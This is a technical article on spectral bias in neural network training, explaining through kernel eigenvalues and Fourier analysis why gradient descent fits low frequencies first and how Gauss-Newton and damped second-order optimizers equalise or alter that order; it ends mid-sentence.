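# Spectral bias in neural network training and how second-order optimizers change it

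## What spectral bias is and how first- and second-order optimizers differ

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training changes those parameters in small steps until the outputs match a set of example targets. Suppose the target is sin(x) + sin(2x), a slow wave plus one of the same height that oscillates twice as fast. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network's output is close to sin(x) alone early in training, and the faster wave appears only later.

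The strength of this ordering depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters. Gradient descent, a first-order method, uses only the slope of the error and shows the bias clearly. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, and some of them, particularly Gauss-Newton, can fit all the waves at nearly the same speed. Researchers disagree about whether this improves or worsens the network's predictions on new data.

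### What "frequency" means here

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum, or more generally an integral, of waves. Each wave is a Fourier component of the function, with its own frequency, amplitude and phase. For a function f of d inputs, the component at frequency k is

f̃(k) = ∫ f(x) e^(−ik·x) dx,

where k is a list of d numbers, one for each input. The size of f̃(k) measures how strongly f oscillates at that rate and in that direction. A gently sloping function has nearly all its weight at small k, while sharp jumps and fine ripples need large k.

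Frequency therefore describes how quickly the output varies as the input varies. It does not refer to how often an example, such as a word, occurs in the training data, or to how fine the detail in a picture is. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that receives the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit and outputs 0 or 1. The frequency that matters for spectral bias is that of the map from pictures to outputs, which is high when a small change in one pixel's brightness can change the output a great deal. Image frequency, by contrast, depends only on the picture, so an evenly grey picture has only the lowest image frequency regardless of how the network responds to it.

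The effect got two names in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues called it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, a 2018 preprint published at a conference in 2019. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) called it the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*. They saw it with gradient descent and with Adam, a popular variant that gives each parameter its own step size, but could not see it clearly when the network started from very large random weights. Spectral bias is one case of a wider simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simpler or stronger structure first, in which "simple" means low-frequency.

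### Residual, Jacobian and tangent kernel

Take N training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and a network f(x, θ) with one output and p parameters, collected in the vector θ. Stack the N outputs into a vector f(θ) and the targets into a vector y. The residual is the difference between them, r = f(θ) − y. The training loss reduces the residual to a single number for the optimizer to lower. The theory mostly uses the squared loss,

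L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − y‖² = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ².

The Jacobian J is the N × p matrix of derivatives of every training output with respect to every parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr. Gradient descent steps against it:

θ ← θ − η Jᵀr,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Large-scale training usually computes each step from a random batch of examples instead of all N, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent.

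A small step Δθ in the parameters changes the outputs by roughly JΔθ. Under gradient descent that change is −η JJᵀr. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the matrix K = JJᵀ as the neural tangent kernel (NTK). K has one row and one column per training example, and its entry for examples i and j is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. A step that corrects the output for j then also moves the output for i. The eigenvectors of K are the kernel modes, patterns of residual across the training set that K rescales without mixing. Gradient descent removes the residual along each mode at a speed set by its eigenvalue, and in common settings the smooth patterns have the large eigenvalues.

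K normally changes during training, because J depends on θ. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stops changing in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial parameters θ₀,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the parameters. The approximation is linear in θ only; as a function of x it can still curve as much as the network allows.

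Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this the lazy regime in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and showed that it doesn't require great width. For almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero, multiplying that output by a large constant means tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the derivatives barely change while the loss falls. In the opposite case, called feature learning or the rich regime, the internal representations and the kernel change substantially. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks did worse when made lazy. Theorems that assume a constant kernel should therefore be treated with caution, since the networks people value most may not satisfy that assumption.

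### Curvature and preconditioning

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current parameters. Curvature is how fast that slope changes along a given direction. In a long, narrow valley, the curvature is high across the valley and low along its floor, so a single learning rate suits only one of the two directions.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, puts first- and second-order methods in one frame. Near the current θ, the optimizer replaces the loss with a quadratic model,

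M(δ) = L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀBδ,

and takes the step δ = −B⁻¹∇L that minimises it. The symmetric matrix B is the curvature matrix. Gradient descent amounts to the choice B = I/η, with I the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in all directions. To stay stable it has to use a value suited to the steepest one. Suppose a quadratic loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With η = 1/100, one step of gradient descent removes all the error in the steep direction and one per cent of it in the flat direction. If each component of the step is instead divided by its own curvature, both errors vanish at once.

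Preconditioning is the general name for this kind of rescaling. A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before the step, θ ← θ − ηP∇L, so that progress speeds up in some directions and slows down in others. The identity gives back gradient descent. Adam uses a diagonal P, built from past gradients, and so ignores interactions between parameters. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the squared loss the Hessian is

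H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²fᵢ,

where ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of output i. The sum on the right can give H directions of negative curvature, along which the quadratic model has no minimum and Newton's step makes no sense.

Gauss-Newton drops that sum and keeps JᵀJ, which never has negative curvature and needs only first derivatives. The omission costs little when the residuals are small, since each dropped term carries a residual as a factor. The update is

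θ ← θ − η (JᵀJ)⁺ Jᵀr.

The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along directions where it is not zero. JᵀJ has no ordinary inverse when there are more parameters than examples, because its rank is then at most N. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024) also describes the method by its effect on the outputs. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the step satisfies JΔθ = −ηr, so for small steps every training output moves the same fraction of the way to its target. This is why Gauss-Newton can equalise the speed of the kernel modes.

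Levenberg-Marquardt adds a multiple of the identity to the curvature matrix:

θ ← θ − η (JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹ Jᵀr.

As the damping μ > 0 shrinks towards zero, the update approaches Gauss-Newton. When μ is much larger than every eigenvalue of JᵀJ, the step is close to −(η/μ)Jᵀr, which is gradient descent with learning rate η/μ. *Soliton Profiles in 1D* (2026) describes both limits for networks that solve differential equations.

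Second-order optimizers use damping because a tiny eigenvalue of JᵀJ can produce an enormous step, while the quadratic model is accurate only near the current parameters. A smaller η would also shorten the step, but Martens points out that it would slow progress in directions where the proposed step was already sensible. Damping mainly shortens the step in directions of low curvature. Heavy damping also makes a second-order optimizer behave more like gradient descent, so experiments that use it are partly experiments on gradient descent.

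The matrix JᵀJ has p² entries, or a trillion for a network with a million parameters, so most large-scale work approximates it, for instance with a separate block for each layer. Buffelli and colleagues argue that these approximations, together with damping, make it hard to tell how much of an observed result comes from Gauss-Newton itself.

### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent starts from a different idea. It measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, where gradient descent measures it by how far the parameters move. Its preconditioner is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

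F = E[∇log p(y|x, θ) ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ],

with the average taken over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions.

For squared loss, the result is Gauss-Newton again. Minimising squared error is the same as fitting a model in which y is normally distributed with mean f(x, θ) and fixed variance σ². In that model, ∇log p equals (y − f)∇f/σ², and the average of (y − f)² is σ² by definition, so F = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]/σ². Averaged over the N training inputs, this is JᵀJ/(Nσ²), and the learning rate absorbs the constant 1/(Nσ²).

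The equality holds for the sample Fisher, which averages over the training inputs. The population Fisher averages over the whole data distribution and is in general a different preconditioner. Martens warns against confusing either of them with the "empirical Fisher", which uses the actual training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. The empirical Fisher takes little computation, and Adam relies on a diagonal version of it, but in general it does not equal the Gauss-Newton matrix.

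Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For this loss, generalised Gauss-Newton replaces JᵀJ with JᵀH_LJ, where H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. If those outputs are the raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, JᵀH_LJ again equals the Fisher.

### Speed, endpoint and error on new data

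Claims about optimizers and spectral bias often conflate three questions with separate answers: how fast training removes the error in each component of the target, which function the network computes when training ends, and how well that function predicts new data. The last is generalisation, which experimenters measure as accuracy or error on test examples not used in training.

Optimizers can end at different functions because a network with more parameters than data points usually has many interpolants, functions that fit every training point exactly but differ in between. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, show this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the interpolant whose parameter vector has the smallest Euclidean length. Preconditioning with the sample Fisher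 changes the path but ends at the same function. Preconditioning with the population Fisher can end at a different interpolant. Which method predicts better depends on the endpoint, the noise in the labels and the shape of the target.

Recent results that seem to conflict often concern different things. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* that a Newton method with low enough regularisation converges uniformly across frequencies in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem is about speed on the training data. Buffelli and colleagues found that exact Gauss-Newton generalised poorly on image classification, which is compatible with the theorem because it concerns error on new data.

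Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, call spectral bias both a blessing and a curse. Whether it helps or hurts depends on what the high frequencies contain. If the targets are a smooth signal plus independent measurement errors, the signal is mostly at low frequencies, while the errors are spread over all of them. Partway through training, a network with spectral bias has learned most of the signal and little of the high-frequency noise, so stopping then can give better predictions than training to the end. Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a noisy sine curve and found that the test error fell, then rose again as the network began to fit the noise. If an optimizer learned every frequency at the same speed, there would be no point in training at which the network had learned most of the signal but little of the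 high-frequency noise.

Fine detail may be an important part of the solution in a physics simulation. Xu and colleagues trained a network to solve a one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = g, which links a potential u to its source g. Their solution contains the terms sin(x) and sin(24x)/36, so the fast wave has only 1/36 of the slow wave's height and looks negligible on a plot. But differentiating twice multiplies the fast wave by 24², or 576, so its height in g is 16, compared with 1 for the slow wave. A network that has learned only the smooth part of u is therefore still missing the largest term in the equation. The network eventually reached the solution, but the high frequencies converged slowly. The Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver, was slow on the low frequencies instead. The fastest approach was to train the network briefly to learn the low frequencies, then switch to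 Jacobi for the rest.

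## Theory: why gradient descent fits low frequencies first

For any kernel that stays constant during training, it follows from linear algebra that each mode's eigenvalue sets how fast the mode is learned. The link between large eigenvalues and low frequencies is less general, because it depends on the network, where the inputs lie and which parameters the optimizer trains.

### How the residual decays along each mode

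Take the squared loss and suppose that K stays constant, as it nearly does in the lazy regime. One step of gradient descent changes the outputs by −ηKr while the targets stay put, so the residual becomes

r ← (I − ηK) r.

K is symmetric, so it has N perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of unit length, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_N ≥ 0. Write eᵢ = vᵢᵀr for the amount of residual along mode i. Multiplying the update by vᵢᵀ and using vᵢᵀK = λᵢvᵢᵀ gives

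eᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ) eᵢ.

No other mode appears on the right, so each component shrinks independently of the rest. Now let every step advance a clock t by η. The change in eᵢ divided by the change in t is −λᵢeᵢ, and as η shrinks towards zero this becomes

deᵢ/dt = −λᵢeᵢ, with the solution eᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) eᵢ(0).

A mode with twice the eigenvalue therefore takes half the time to shrink by any given factor, and a mode with eigenvalue zero never shrinks.

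A larger learning rate would speed up every mode, but the largest eigenvalue limits how large the rate can be. The residual along mode i shrinks only if 1 − ηλᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The top mode sets the strictest limit, η < 2/λ₁, and a larger step makes the residual along that mode grow without bound. With the safe choice η = 1/λ₁, the residual along the top mode vanishes in one step, while mode i keeps a fraction 1 − λᵢ/λ₁ of its residual at each step. If λᵢ is a thousandth of λ₁, gradient descent needs about 4,600 steps to reduce the residual along mode i to one per cent of its initial value. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) accordingly uses the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest as a direct measure of spectral bias.

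The kernel of a real network is only approximately constant. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of the rule that allows for this in networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the kernel is scaled so that each step removes a fraction of the residual along a mode equal to that mode's eigenvalue. After T steps, the residual along the leading modes, those with eigenvalues of at least λ, is at most 2(1 − λ)^T times its starting size, plus a small error. The theorem requires enough examples and hidden units, but the number of units depends on λ, not on the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel. A network too narrow to fit all its training data can therefore still learn the leading modes at this rate.

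### Why slow waves have large eigenvalues

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each of the m hidden units multiplies the input by its weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation. The number m is the network's width. The constant bⱼ is called the bias term and is unrelated to spectral bias. The most common activation in this theory is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0).

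Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle, x = (cos φ, sin φ), and the initial weights are random with no preferred direction. Rotating both inputs then leaves the average kernel unchanged, so in a very wide network it depends only on the angle between them: K(φ, ψ) = κ(φ − ψ). With many inputs, applying the kernel to a residual r amounts to a weighted average around the circle,

(Kr)(φ) = (1/2π) ∫ κ(φ − ψ) r(ψ) dψ.

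This operation is a convolution. Put in the wave r(ψ) = e^(ikψ) and substitute u = φ − ψ. The integral becomes

e^(ikφ) · (1/2π) ∫ κ(u) e^(−iku) du = λₖ e^(ikφ).

Applying the kernel to a Fourier wave gives the same wave multiplied by a number. So the kernel modes are the Fourier waves, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is the k-th Fourier coefficient of κ.

For a ReLU network with bias terms, κ is a broad hump that peaks where the two inputs coincide. Averaging with κ as the weight preserves most of a slow wave but nearly cancels a fast one, because a fast wave has many peaks and troughs under the hump.

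The least smooth point of κ determines how fast the eigenvalues fall at high frequency. The derivative of a ReLU unit's output with respect to wⱼ or bⱼ jumps from zero where the unit becomes active. With bias terms that start at zero, two inputs an angle δ apart lie on opposite sides of that jump for a fraction δ/π of the units. The kernel therefore falls linearly on both sides of its peak, forming a corner at δ = 0. The Fourier coefficients of a function with a corner fall as 1/k².

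### The exact rates on a circle

Suppose first that λₖ is exactly 1/k². The residual at frequency 1 shrinks to 1 per cent of its starting size by time ln(100) ≈ 4.6, when the residual at frequency 10 has shrunk by less than 5 per cent. Frequency 10 has an eigenvalue of 1/100, so its residual takes 100 times as long, about 460, to shrink to 1 per cent.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network on the circle that trains only its hidden layer. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis, extended the calculation to training both layers and found

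- λ₁ = 1/4 + 1/π²,
- λₖ = (k² + 3) / (π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2,
- λₖ = 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3.

Both formulas for higher k approach 1/(π²k²), but λ₁ is well above that curve. Frequency 10 therefore takes about 330 times as long to fit as frequency 1 in this network, rather than the 100 times that 1/k² scaling would give.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue with bias terms | Learning time relative to k = 1 | The same if λₖ = 1/k² | Eigenvalue without bias terms |
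|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.351 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.0788 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 41 | 16 | 0.0086 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 330 | 100 | 0.00106 |
| 20 | 0.000256 | 1,370 | 400 | 0.000256 |

The zeros in the last column appear because no combination of ReLU units without bias terms can produce frequency 3, 5 or 7. The ReLU function equals z/2 + |z|/2. Without a bias term, the z/2 part of every unit is a wave of frequency 1 on the circle. The |z|/2 part takes the same value at opposite points, so it contains only even frequencies. Basri and colleagues fitted a network of this kind to 51 points from a wave of frequency 3, training only the output weights. The network passed through every point by combining even frequencies, but it was badly wrong between the points. Trainable bias terms restore the missing frequencies, even when all the biases start at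 zero.

Their experiments on single waves also support the exponent. They counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, that a network needed to reduce its error to 5 per cent. With bias terms, the count grew as k^1.94 both for a network with one hidden layer and for one with five. A ten-layer residual network, which has connections that skip over layers, gave k^2.11. The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, whereas the theory assumes infinite width. A classification version of the task trained with cross-entropy, which the derivation above does not cover, gave k^2.34.

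Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found that at high frequencies the eigenvalues decayed with the same exponent for every depth they tried. At low frequencies the eigenvalues fell more slowly for deep networks, so a deep network, unlike a shallow one, should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

### More than two inputs

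On a sphere, spherical harmonics replace sine waves, and their degree k replaces frequency. At high degree, the eigenvalues of a shallow ReLU network fall as k^(−D), where D is the number of input coordinates. They therefore fall as 1/k² on the circle (D = 2) and as 1/k³ on an ordinary sphere (D = 3). On the ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues measured learning times that grew as k^2.87 for a shallow network with bias terms and as k^3.13 for a deep residual network.

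Published formulas look inconsistent because d sometimes means the number of coordinates and sometimes the dimension of the surface, which is one less. Cao and colleagues use d for the surface dimension, so their k^(−d−1) is the same rate as k^(−D), where D is the number of coordinates. Their result is a lower bound on the nonzero eigenvalues. Their network has no bias terms, so the eigenvalues for odd degrees from 3 upwards are again zero.

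At high degree, doubling k multiplies the learning time by 2^D, which is 4 on the circle, 8 on the ordinary sphere and 1,024 with ten inputs. In realistic data, the number of coordinates is far larger than any degree a network could plausibly learn, and there Cao and colleagues' lower bound becomes d^(−k+1). For 784-pixel images, going from degree 2 to degree 4 lowers that bound by a factor of about 600,000. Higher degrees also require more data, because the number of independent harmonics below degree k grows as d^(k−1), and N examples cannot determine more than N of them.

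### A second argument, from the network's own spectrum

Rahaman and colleagues reached the same ordering without assuming a constant kernel. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. They proved that, for a network with d inputs, the Fourier transform of this function falls with frequency k as k^(−d−1) in almost every direction. It falls most slowly, as k^(−2), in directions perpendicular to the creases.

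The constant in front of these powers is at most the number of linear regions times the steepest slope of the network. The sizes of the weight matrices limit that slope, and gradient descent can enlarge the matrices only gradually, so the network needs time to produce a high-frequency wave with a large amplitude. In Rahaman and colleagues' curve-fitting runs, the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

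The same calculation gives an upper limit on the speed of learning. Differentiating the network's Fourier transform with respect to a parameter slows its decay by at most one power of k. With a single input, the residual at frequency k can therefore change no faster than a constant times 1/k, as Rahaman and colleagues show for a target that consists of one wave. The kernel calculation gave 1/k², which is consistent with this limit. If the residual consists of that one wave, the gradient of the loss contributes another factor of 1/k, and the two rates agree.

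This argument covers networks of any width and depth, including those whose features change during training. However, it gives only an upper bound on the speed, and that bound rises as the weights grow, so it can't be used to predict how many steps a given frequency will take to fit.

High frequencies also seem more sensitive to small changes in the parameters. After training, Rahaman and colleagues moved the parameters a short distance in random directions, and the high-frequency part of the output degraded much more than the low-frequency part. A network can produce high frequencies only when many parameters are closely coordinated.

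Xu and colleagues made a related argument for smooth activations such as tanh, an S-shaped function. The Fourier transform of tanh(wx) at frequency k falls roughly as e^(−πk/(2|w|)). At k = 10, that factor is about 0.0000002 for a weight of 1 and about 0.2 for a weight of 10. Units with small weights therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient at high frequencies, but units with large weights contribute substantially. This explains why Xu and colleagues could not see the bias clearly when training started from very large weights.

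### Which activations weaken the bias

The constant-kernel theory also predicts that smoother activations strengthen spectral bias. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall as a power of k for ReLU but exponentially for infinitely smooth activations such as tanh and GELU (a rounded ReLU).

One measurement seems to contradict this. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) reports a decay of k^(−2.01) for a four-layer tanh network with 128 units per layer, and presents this as the theoretical rate for smooth activations. The choice of inputs may explain the difference. If the inputs lie on an interval whose ends do not join up, projecting even a smooth kernel onto Fourier waves generally gives a decay of 1/k², because the mismatch at the ends acts like a jump. The waves are also not the kernel's eigenvectors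 in that case, so the projections need not equal its eigenvalues. A 1/k² decay measured this way would not show that tanh networks learn high frequencies as easily as ReLU networks do.

How fast the eigenvalues decay also depends on which layers the optimizer trains. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) studies a model on an interval that combines ReLU units with fixed switching points and trains only their output weights. Applying its kernel to a function f gives a function w with w⁗ = f. Differentiating a wave of frequency k four times multiplies it by a factor proportional to k⁴, so the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴. They fall this fast because the model's derivative with respect to an output weight is the ReLU itself, which bends at its switching point. The derivatives with respect to the hidden-layer parameters jump there instead, so training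 the hidden layer slows the decay to 1/k².

Hong and colleagues found the same fourth power in 2022. According to Dolean, they found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grew as the fourth power of the number of ReLU features, and that other activations gave smaller ratios and less spectral bias.

One remedy is to make each unit local. A ReLU unit stays active from its switching point to the edge of the data, so the units overlap heavily and their combined outputs are mostly smooth. Dolean multiplied each unit by a small triangular window that is zero outside the unit's neighbourhood. On one-dimensional regression with models of equal size, this reduced the spread of learning rates from 190,000 to 4.5, and some improvement remained when the hidden layer was also trained. Gradient descent learns the frequencies at nearly equal speeds if the features give the kernel nearly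 equal eigenvalues, so it does not always produce spectral bias.

### Unevenly spread inputs

Real inputs cluster, and the convolution argument then fails, because each region contributes to the average in proportion to the number of inputs in it. Basri and colleagues solved the case of a circle divided into arcs, each with its own constant density p. Within an arc, a kernel mode f with eigenvalue λ satisfies

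f″ = −(p/πλ) f.

The solutions are waves with local frequency ω = √(p/πλ), so a single mode oscillates faster where the data density p is higher. Since λ = p/(πω²), the time to learn a wave of frequency ω in a given region grows as ω²/p. An experiment on three arcs with densities in the ratio 1:2:4 confirmed this, with measured learning speeds in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89. On an ordinary sphere the effect was weaker than expected, with a fourfold difference in density giving about a threefold difference in speed.

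Within each region, the network still learns low frequencies first, but this order doesn't hold across the whole data set. A network can learn high-frequency detail in a dense region before it has learned the low-frequency trend in a sparse one. This weakens the case for stopping early to avoid fitting noise, since the network may already have fitted noise in the dense region by the time it has learned the signal everywhere.

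Cao and colleagues also tested three nonuniform distributions of ten-dimensional inputs, including a mixture of three stretched Gaussians. The network still learned low-degree harmonics faster, although these were no longer the exact kernel modes. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) develops a theory for such data by weighting each example in the loss so that the sum over the data approximates a uniform integral over the sphere. This roughly means giving isolated points more weight. The eigenvalues for uniform data then apply again, up to the error in approximating the integral.

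Yu and colleagues also showed that a different loss can cancel or reverse the bias. Their loss, a squared Sobolev norm, multiplies the squared error at degree k by roughly k^(2s), where the user chooses s. On the circle, the kernel contributes a factor of 1/k², so s = 1 makes all frequencies fit at roughly the same speed, and a larger s makes high frequencies fit first.

The favoured patterns can depend even more strongly on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that very deep networks in the lazy regime favour the principal modes of the data set, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the matrix of inputs. These coincide with low frequencies only for certain inputs. In the paper's example, each input is a list of random waves evaluated at one point. The usual bias towards low frequencies appears if the frequencies of those waves average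 zero, and shifting the average moves the favoured band away from zero.

### Finite samples and finite width

The exact formulas assume infinitely many inputs and hidden units. Kalvankar measured what happens on the circle when each assumption fails separately, looking only at a fixed set of low frequencies.

When n random inputs replace the continuous circle, the waves are no longer exactly perpendicular, and the kernel mixes them slightly. Kalvankar proved that these errors shrink as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 4,096 inputs, each wave at first decayed at its predicted rate. Later the curves for some waves flattened, because slight mixing from slower components is large relative to a component that has almost vanished.

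The n^(−1/2) error is absolute, so it can be large relative to the eigenvalues, which are small. At frequency 10 the eigenvalue is about 0.001, and 1/√n falls below that only when n reaches nearly a million. Kalvankar's bounds are conservative and the measured errors were smaller, but the guarantee is much stronger for the first few frequencies than for the rest.

To test whether the eigenvalues cause the differences in speed, Kalvankar also divided each wave's update by its predicted eigenvalue. The waves then decayed at similar speeds. Gauss-Newton evens out the speeds in the same way, but does so by using curvature.

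The result is similar at finite width as long as the kernel stays frozen at its initial value. With m hidden units, the frozen kernel differs from the infinite-width one by an amount of order m^(−1/2) on the same low frequencies. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* likewise argues that extra width shifts the eigenvalues but that they still decay with the same power of k. If so, a larger network of the same kind would have the same spectral bias.

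In any real network, the kernel evolves during training instead of staying fixed. Kalvankar found that in narrow networks the evolving kernel reached a lower loss than the frozen one, mainly because its lowest-frequency components grew stronger. Its modes did not move closer to pure waves, and some moved further away. Feature learning therefore strengthened the low-frequency bias in these experiments. The advantage over the frozen kernel shrank as the networks became wider. Kalvankar tested only one kind of network, with inputs on a circle, and describes a formal theory of the evolving kernel as the main open problem.

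Proofs that a finite network stays close to its fixed kernel can require impractically large widths. Basri and colleagues' theorem for deep networks needs a width of at least order n²⁴ for n training points, or 10⁴⁸ units when n is 100. Networks with a few hundred units per layer nevertheless learned single waves at close to the predicted rates. The theory evidently holds well beyond the conditions of its proofs, but experiments have to determine how far.

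### What a fixed kernel leaves out

When the kernel changes, both its eigenvalues and its modes depend on time, and the equation for each component becomes

deᵢ/dt = −λᵢ(t) eᵢ + (dvᵢ/dt)ᵀ r.

The last term appears because the modes rotate. It transfers residual from one mode to another, so the residual in one mode can grow even while the total loss falls. A fixed-kernel theory sets this term to zero and uses a kernel that depends on the inputs and the initial parameters but not on the targets. It therefore cannot describe a network that learns from the targets which features are useful.

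Even with accurate eigenvalues, the theory predicts a frequency ordering only if the modes resemble waves. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained several models to turn the source term of a Poisson equation into its solution, and computed each model's kernel near the end of training, including Adam's rescaling. In ordinary fully connected networks, each slow mode was spread over many frequencies, and the remaining error was about equally large at nearly all of them. Because the true solution gets smaller as frequency rises, the error relative to the solution grew with frequency. This looks like spectral bias on the usual plot, although the network was not learning the high frequencies any more slowly.

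## Theory: what Gauss-Newton and damped updates do to the learning order

Under gradient descent, the kernel K multiplies the residual at every step, so the eigenvalues of K set the learning speeds. A preconditioner replaces K with a different matrix, which can change the learning order or eliminate it.

### The preconditioned kernel

Write the preconditioner as M⁻¹, where M is the curvature matrix that the optimizer uses. One step moves the parameters by −ηM⁻¹Jᵀr. To first order, the outputs change by J times that amount, so

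r ← (I − η JM⁻¹Jᵀ) r.

When M = I, the update is gradient descent and JM⁻¹Jᵀ is K. For any other fixed M, the argument about decaying modes still holds, with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of JM⁻¹Jᵀ replacing those of K.

Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, use this matrix to compare many optimizers at once. Their test is what they call the isotropic condition,

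JM⁻¹Jᵀ = αI for some number α > 0.

Every pattern of residuals then shrinks at the same rate. After t steps the residual is (1 − αη)ᵗ times its initial value, whatever the eigenvalues of K. With η = 1/α, training would finish in a single step if the network were exactly linear in its parameters.

Levenberg-Marquardt uses M = JᵀJ + μI. Multiplying out shows that (JᵀJ + μI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(K + μI), and therefore

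J(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀ = K(K + μI)⁻¹.

This matrix has the same eigenvectors as K, but each eigenvalue λ becomes λ/(λ + μ). The residual along mode i follows

deᵢ/dt = −[λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ)] eᵢ,

as Jiang and colleagues derive. When μ shrinks to zero, the rate tends to 1 for every positive eigenvalue and stays at 0 for a zero eigenvalue. That limit is Gauss-Newton. In finite-precision arithmetic a tiny eigenvalue looks the same as zero, so software computes the pseudo-inverse with a cutoff ε and treats anything smaller as zero. The Gauss-Newton rate is then 1 for modes with λ > ε and 0 for the rest.

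The table compares the three methods on four modes, with μ = 0.01 for Levenberg-Marquardt. The last three columns give the time each method takes to reduce the error along a mode by a factor of 100.

| Eigenvalue λ (also the gradient-descent rate) | Levenberg-Marquardt rate | Gauss-Newton rate | Time, gradient descent | Time, Levenberg-Marquardt | Time, Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
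| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1 | 46 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 1 | 461 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 1 (0 if ε is above 0.001) | 4,605 | 51 | 4.6 (never if ε is above 0.001) |

Gradient descent learns the fastest mode 1,000 times as quickly as the slowest. Damped updates reduce that ratio to about 11, and Gauss-Newton reduces it to 1. The largest eigenvalue here is 1, so all three methods can use similar learning rates, and their learning times can be compared as step counts. These counts don't reflect total computation, because a Gauss-Newton step requires much more computation than a gradient descent step.

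Damping sets a soft threshold at λ = μ. Modes well above it learn at nearly full speed, while those well below it learn at a rate close to λ/μ, so a tenfold difference in their eigenvalues still produces about a tenfold difference in speed. With μ = 10 in the table, all four modes would fall below the threshold and the ratio would be back at 909.

For the eigenvalues on the circle, with damping μ = 0.001 on the same scale, Levenberg-Marquardt learns frequency 1 at a rate of 0.997, frequency 10 at 0.51 and frequency 20 at 0.20. Frequency 1 is therefore learned about 5 times as fast as frequency 20, compared with 1,370 times as fast under gradient descent. Because the eigenvalues fall as 1/k², doubling the frequency that is learned at half speed requires dividing μ by four.

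### Gauss-Newton as gradient descent on the outputs

Why Gauss-Newton equalises the rates is easier to see if we treat the squared loss ½‖f − y‖² as a function of the outputs alone. Its curvature is then the same in every direction. If an optimizer could adjust the outputs directly, gradient descent would give dr/dt = −r, and every error would shrink at the same rate. The unequal rates under gradient descent on the parameters come entirely from how the outputs depend on the parameters.

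Gauss-Newton undoes that link by solving JΔθ = −ηr for the parameter step. With more parameters than training outputs there are many solutions, and the pseudo-inverse picks the shortest,

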